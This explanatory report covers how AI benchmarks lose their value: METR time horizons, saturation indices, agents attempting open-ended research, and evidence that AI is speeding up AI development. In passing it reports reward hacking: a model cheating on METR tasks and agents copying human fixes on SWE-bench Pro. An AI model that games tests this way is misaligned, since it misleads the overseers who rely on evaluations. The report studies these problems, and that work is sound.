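When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter and more relevant to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons, with 95% intervals, from METR's data file as of October 2026.

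| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. Headlines about the 50% horizon therefore suggested a much larger gain in reliable work than the 80% horizon supports.

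The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was mostly within this range, so it probably took less improvement than a tenfold rise would higher up the scale.

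The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth per year from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9.

### How the time horizon reached its limit

Time horizons have no maximum, but measuring them still requires tasks that models fail. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes this as the upper edge of METR's range, where METR warns that measurements are noisy.

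The formula shows why a few long tasks aren't enough to measure a model's horizon precisely. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that a is about 0.6, so the model's expected success rate falls from 50% on 12-hour tasks to about 40% on 24-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. With five tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 22 points, so METR could hardly distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 48-hour one.

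Cheating is another problem. METR obtained three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. With so few long tasks available, how a few suspicious successes are scored can change the estimate substantially.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at programming. When METR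 had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside companies suggest a larger gap between tests and real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's chart. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend had predicted. The great advantage of these records is that they cover real jobs, but staff may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

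### Giving agents a whole research question

Most tests of automated AI research have a score to improve, such as how fast a small model trains. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research without such a score. They gave it the main question of an unpublished paper and had that paper's authors grade the agent's own paper as if for a conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

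The researchers did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for the model's own use, time on specialised chips for experiments, and full web access.

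The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The logs show where the work went wrong. The first agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The second tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. It then argued in a paper that no such detector could exist, although it had more than 100 hours left. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected both agents' work and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

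To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a better, real-world data set, but it made most of the same mistakes and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Nobody graded a human-written paper on the same questions under the same conditions, so the scores can't be adjusted for the graders' strictness the way METR adjusted for it when maintainers reviewed patches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they published the reviews, and the criticisms are specific enough for other experts to check.

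Ordinary peer review would avoid some of these biases but is unreliable in other ways. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

The results are good evidence that these agents could not yet manage an open-ended project alone. They are weaker evidence about later models, since scores on ARC-AGI have risen quickly from very low to high. The researchers' colleagues had underestimated part of what the agents could do. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research.

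### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An agent that can't run a project may still save researchers a lot of time. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

METR reached a different conclusion two months later, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason for the acceleration.

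METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR considers both the size and the cause of the acceleration very uncertain, and puts the pace at between 1.3 and 3 times the old one.

This is consistent with the rejected papers, because Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant and still supply much of the judgment that the agents lacked. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

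However, the acceleration is itself a benchmark result. Infobae reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. AI assistance may be most useful for improving the skills that such tasks measure. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible, but outsiders can't test them.

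Staff estimates are much higher than the index. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. These are also reasons to be cautious about the staff survey on Opus 4.6, although its question was different and more precise.

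The findings matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain, or each improvement could help produce the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the second case would happen in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training computation.

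The main loop has three steps. More research effort leads to more efficient training methods, better methods produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the three effects:

loop strength = r × c × e

Here r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last term, e, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more index point. If the product of r, c and e is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

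With these values, e has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per index point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that e has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop strength is then about 0.6, so a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%, and the effect dies away.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, partly because companies use far more computing power to run coding agents. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether the acceleration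 is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. It depends on models that are good at improving training methods, and they may get better at this quickly without equal progress in other valuable work. The acceleration can also run out. Suppose that training has two necessary stages with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage free would halve the total cost, but any further savings would have to come from the other stage.

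### Replacements for fixed tests

Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one feature of the classic reasoning test: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, or human experts who do better than AI.

FrontierMath: Open Problems collects unsolved problems from mathematicians who would like to see them solved, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. A success is hard to dismiss, because no answer existed for the model to memorise. But once someone publishes a solution, the problem is less useful for testing later models. A failure is weak evidence of safety, since a model could be dangerous long before it can solve problems that professional mathematicians have been unable to solve.

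Other tests have no top score. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used it to compare the cost of human and AI research. METR calculated from interviews and an AI model's estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and the AI system achieve equal gains. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money.

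The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, a gain that would have cost roughly $3,750 in human work. This method measures how much research a given sum buys rather than just whether an agent passed. However, the human cost is very uncertain, and the competition covers one narrow problem with a clear score.

Very long tasks can have exact answers. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, by reading its documentation and observing how it behaves. Larger programs can make the task harder. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said on Epoch AI's podcast that agents had rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. He had intended the benchmark to be very hard, but models could do many of its early tasks before its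 release.

Human judges can assess work that has no exact answer. Greg Burnham points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI-written proofs by the same rules as the students' proofs. He suggests using other existing contests and review systems in the same way. Human judging costs more and takes longer than automatic marking, and the disagreements at NeurIPS show that it can be inconsistent.

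An uplift trial measures what AI adds to people's abilities. Researchers randomly give some participants an AI system and the others only ordinary tools, then compare the results. Such a trial comes closer than a quiz about viruses to measuring whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon. But these trials take months, and developers release newer models in the meantime. METR's method for measuring programmers' productivity also became less reliable, so METR considered using surveys and records of ordinary work.

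Outside assessors can examine evidence that never appears in a benchmark. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and found that the report understated the acceleration. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this without access to that data.

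But their readers have to trust them. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report and, according to Infobae, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it depends on companies for access.

### Can better tests keep up?

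Burnham calls this "a golden age of benchmarking", because researchers have more to find out as models become more capable. Any task that people want an AI system to do, but that it can't do, can be the starting point for a benchmark. He recommends trying a few sample tasks first, so that nobody spends six months on a test that models can already pass. He thinks even a benchmark that is saturated on release is useful, because it shows what models can do.

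Adamczewski is less sure that benchmarks will be as informative as they used to be, but he expects funding to grow as the answers become more important. Teams can write many tasks at the same time, and he guesses that AI already doubles the speed of his work on benchmarks.

Pessimists can reply that money doesn't shorten every step. Somebody still has to think of good tasks, and both Burnham and Adamczewski say that AI systems have poor taste in choosing them. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful supports their view. If AI speeds up model development more than it speeds up the design of tests, the tests will fall further behind the models.

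Burnham wants to learn what AI systems can do, so a success is informative, but a safety official who has to rule out a dangerous ability needs to see failures. A test that is saturated on release can't provide them. Even a better test can't solve this problem indefinitely. As the METR researcher points out, the search for upper bounds assumes that AI systems are not yet dangerous, and once they are, an accurate test will no longer be reassuring.

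## How benchmarks lose their value over time

GPQA, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam have all become less useful since their release, at different speeds and for different reasons. The table compares them, with separate rows for the newer versions of SWE-bench and ARC-AGI. The opening score is an early result from a leading system. The causes in the last column are partly a matter of judgment.

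| Test | Launch | Opening score | Latest score | Time to near the ceiling | What wore it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Late 2023 | 39% | 96.3% (October 2026) | About 2 years | Mostly real mastery of such questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 80.9% (February 2026) | About 18 months | Unfair tests, contamination |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 89.9% (September 2026, vendors' scores) | About 10 months | Broken tasks, copied repairs |
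| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% | 97.5% (July 2026) | About 6 years | Reasoning models, perhaps practice on similar puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% | 92.5% (July 2026) | About 16 months | Better reasoning models, perhaps practice on similar puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | Under 6 months, with one harness only | Better models and a better harness |
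| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 8.0% | 40.4% (February 2026, text-only) | Not reached by February 2026 | Disputed answer keys, which lower the ceiling |

"Near the ceiling" here means above 90%, except on the two SWE-bench sets, where it means about the highest score that should be possible given the flawed tasks. GPQA's latest score comes from Artificial Analysis. ARC Prize measured both ARC-AGI-3 scores, using a different harness for each. Humanity's Last Exam began with very low scores partly because its makers kept only questions that models had failed. The latest scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified date from February 2026. At the end of November 2026, a model ranking in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, included GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, so several of these figures may already be out of date.

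In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host estimates that most benchmarks now last for months and very good ones for a year or two. Most benchmarks in the table fit this estimate. ARC-AGI-1 lasted much longer, but for about five of its six years, the kind of model that could solve it didn't exist. Versions 2 and 3 came out after such models existed, which helps explain why they lost their value so much faster.

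### Why the cause matters

Suppose the best score on a programming test has stayed near 80% for six months. If the unsolved tasks are faulty, models may have mastered everything the test can measure, and the plateau isn't evidence that progress has slowed. If those tasks are sound, the plateau may reflect a real weakness in the models. The harness may also be preventing models from showing what they can do. If some of the solutions were in the training data, models would score below 80% on new tasks of the same kind.

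OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found both unfair tests, which lower scores, and memorised fixes, which raise them. Nobody knows how much memorisation raises scores, so the two errors can't be assumed to cancel out. A score of 80.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model could fix a new bug, and could be too high or too low.

The harness largely caused one low score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI describes a public game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was kept between moves and older material was condensed. The earlier score was accurate for that test, but it was not an upper bound on the model's ability.

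Scores can also rise because of a new way of running models. This is a real gain in what people can get from the models, but each answer may cost much more.

Finding the cause takes evidence other than the score. Experts can check the items that models fail, as OpenAI's engineers did. Testers can rerun a model with different settings. To look for contamination, they can write new items of the same kind and see whether the score drops. OpenAI did something like this after GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

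GPQA Diamond is the benchmark most likely to have lost its value because models really improved. Its makers checked the questions carefully, and scores rose across many developers' models. But the questions are public, so some contamination is possible there too.

### A survey of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in how benchmarks lose their value. They started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers, kept those in regular use with up-to-date results, and added others to cover a wider range of designs. The final set had 60 text-based benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam.

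For each one, they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α )

Here n is the number of test items, and α (alpha) is a setting between 0 and 1. If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9.

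The ordinary formula for a standard error uses α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5, which treats a test of n items as if it had only √n. They did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to dominate the results.

This choice has a large effect. For example, on a 198-question test such as GPQA Diamond, the first model might score 96% and the fifth 93%.

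| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 14 | 198 |
| Standard error of the gap | 8.6 points | 2.3 points |
| R | 0.35 | 1.31 |
| Saturation index S | 0.88 (high) | 0.18 (low) |

The actual scores on GPQA Diamond are closer together. In Vals AI's final ranking, from September 2026, the first model scored 95.45% and the fifth 93.94%. With these scores, raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowers the index from 0.97 to 0.64 and changes its label from "very high" to "moderate".

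For GPQA, the ordinary formula (α = 1) estimates the noise more realistically than the version with α = 0.5. Epoch AI measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The formula also gives 2.6 points with α = 1, but it gives 9.6 with α = 0.5. A somewhat larger figure than 2.6 is defensible, because public leaderboards combine scores from different set-ups, and Epoch AI points out that choices at every stage of testing can affect the result. But independent testers often agree closely when they use similar settings. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4% in Vals AI's test and 95.3% in Artificial Analysis's.

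### What the count of 29 means

To test how much their results depended on α, Akhtar and colleagues changed it from 0.5 to 1. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The ranking from most to least saturated changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Their survey is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

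The count of 29 is also likely to be high. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R² by √n, so the index falls for every benchmark whose first and fifth scores differ. The table shows the effect on five benchmarks for which Akhtar and colleagues give full details.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S at α = 0.5 | S at α = 1 | R at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
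| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.01 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.01 | 8.7 |

Switching to α = 1 while keeping the same labels would make the labels misleading. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, would have "low" saturation even though its top five models all score between 98.2% and 99.2%. By the usual statistical standard, two scores differ reliably only if R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an index below about 0.02. A test can therefore have an index well below 0.7 and still fail to separate its best models.

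The last column of the table, which avoids this problem, suggests that LiveBench and MATH-500 could not reliably separate the first model from the fifth, while the other three could. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that counts towards the 29, would then not qualify as saturated. GPQA Diamond would still be no more useful for comparing the top models than people thought, since R is only 1.31 in the invented example and 0.67 for Vals AI's real scores.

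### Age, secrecy and expert authors

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and in 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is in the expected direction, because developers have had longer to improve on older benchmarks and more chances to train on them, but it is not statistically significant in this simple comparison. Even with 20 benchmarks in each group, the standard error would be about 16 points, which is larger than the 11.6-point difference.

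The real effect of age could be larger than these figures suggest. The survey covered only benchmarks with regular use and recent results, so it left out old ones that everyone had abandoned, some probably because they were saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues considered many properties of the benchmarks together, the two most consistent predictors of saturation were age and size, with larger tests being less saturated. But the index's formula includes size, so if two tests have the same top scores, the larger one automatically gets a lower index. The result for size therefore doesn't show that larger tests lose their value more slowly.

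Benchmark makers often keep test items private to prevent contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and conclude that secrecy alone is not a reliable defence. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether secrecy helps a great deal or not at all. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

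Keeping a benchmark's questions private makes high scores easier to believe, but it may not keep the benchmark useful for much longer. If models get better at the task, as they did on ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles, their scores still approach the maximum.

The survey also found that tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. GPQA remained useful for two years, which is consistent with this finding. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but by July 2026 the best scores on its first two versions were above 90%.

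The comparison between multiple-choice and open-answer benchmarks is more informative because it covers 28 of one kind and 31 of the other, with similar ages. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two. Removing GPQA's four answer options would have made guessing harder, but there is little reason to think it would have kept the test useful for much longer.

### Saturation and stagnation

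Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated if the best models' scores on it are statistically similar and close to the highest the test allows. If the scores are similar but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. The distinction matters for forecasting because a stagnated benchmark still has room to record an improvement.

Akhtar and colleagues' index doesn't capture this distinction because it uses the best score so far as an estimate of the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its best models score only about 79%. They describe this as probable stagnation but still count the benchmark among the 29.

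GPQA shows that similar top scores can make a test look exhausted when it is not. The top five scores that Akhtar and colleagues recorded in 2025 ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. With 198 questions and α = 0.5, the index for these scores is 0.88, which is classed as "high". Yet the best score later rose by more than eight points.

Scores can also stop rising because researchers lose interest in a benchmark and stop working on it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from two other causes, which are that the technology has stopped improving or that scores have reached the ceiling. It also describes benchmarks on which scores rose suddenly after a long flat period, such as PROTEINS, a test of classifying proteins by their structure.

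The item response formula shows how such a burst can make a test useful again. If the items have a discrimination of 1, two models whose abilities are 5 and 4 units below the items' difficulty have expected scores of 0.7% and 1.8%, which are too close to tell apart reliably on a test of ordinary size. If a new training method then adds 4 units to both abilities, the expected scores become 27% and 50%, and the same difference in ability is easy to see.

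On a saturated test, the same improvement would instead narrow the gap between two models, moving their scores from 88% and 95% to 99.8% and 99.9%.

ARC-AGI-1 went through this kind of recovery. Before 2024, nearly all language models scored close to zero on it, so it showed little about how they differed. It then separated reasoning models clearly for more than a year. Humanity's Last Exam changed in a similar way on a smaller scale. In early 2025, o1 and DeepSeek R1 scored 8.0% and 8.5%, but in Akhtar and colleagues' later data the first- and fifth-ranked models were 11.4 points apart.

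A new kind of model can't make a test informative again if most of the unsolved items are faulty, as seems to be the case on SWE-bench Verified. When a test with stalled scores does become informative again, the new models may be solving its items differently, so researchers have to recheck what the scores predict.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before anyone aims at a score, it rises mainly when the underlying ability does. Once a high score brings customers or prestige, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve improving the ability.

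The website Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by the votes of its visitors, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that an undisclosed policy let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and release only the one with the best score.

Testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score can raise the result even if every version is equally good. In the ranking from November 2026, a newly listed model's score has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. If this is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 5 points. The best of ten equally good versions would then score, on average, about 8 points above its true level through luck alone, which is more than the 6 points between fifth and tenth place in that ranking.

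The luck should fade as new votes come in after release, if the site stops counting the old ones. The versions usually differ in style as well as ability, so choosing the one voters like best also favors whatever wins votes, such as a confident tone or attractive formatting, and this effect lasts longer than the luck. Companies with closed models also received between 54.3% and 70.1% of the site's data, which they could use to learn what visitors ask and prefer.

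Some targets remain useful despite Goodhart's law. A target does the most damage when there is an easier way to reach it than improving the ability it is meant to measure. On SWE-bench Pro, looking up the human fix was often easier than working one out. When testers blocked these lookups, the score fell but became more meaningful.

### Uses of a saturated test

A saturated test still provides a lower bound on a model's ability. If a new model scores 95% on GPQA Diamond under sound conditions, it can answer most self-contained science questions of that kind and is better at them than GPT-4 was in 2023. The bound applies to average performance and doesn't guarantee success on every question. In May 2026, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question from GSM8K, an old set of grade-school math problems. He calls it something of a trick question, which people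 also get wrong.

Developers can also use an old test to check for regressions, meaning lost abilities. They often change a model to make it cheaper, faster or safer, and a change may accidentally damage something else. A fall from 95% to 85% on GPQA Diamond is about 20 questions, more than three standard errors even if one treats the two runs as independent. A fall of one or two points would be too small to interpret.

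The same check can reveal a fault in the testing software. In Vals AI's ranking, Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 34.9%, while Mistral Small 3.1, a much cheaper model from March 2025, scores 44.2%. The newer model may be worse at these questions, or something may have gone wrong with its settings or answer format. The score doesn't show which, but it is a good reason to read the transcripts. Transcripts can also contain information about a model's ability when its answers are correct.

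A test that no longer separates the best models may still separate cheaper ones. OpenAI's inexpensive models GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna score 63.4%, 77.5% and 91.7% respectively in Vals AI's ranking, and these gaps of about 14 points are far too large to be noise.

Benchmarks can also show how the cost of reaching a given score changes over time. GPT-5.6 Luna has the same score as Gemini 3 Pro, which was near the top of the ranking when it came out in November 2025. Luna costs less than an eighth as much per question, based on Vals AI's figures for prices and answer lengths.

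Many researchers already use leaderboards in much this way. The computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) were sceptical of the scores but used them as "weak priors", rough filters for deciding which models to try. GPQA can still serve as such a filter for someone choosing a cheap model. It can't show that Luna would match Gemini 3 Pro on other work, because a developer can train a small model to do well on this type of question without giving it the larger model's broader knowledge.
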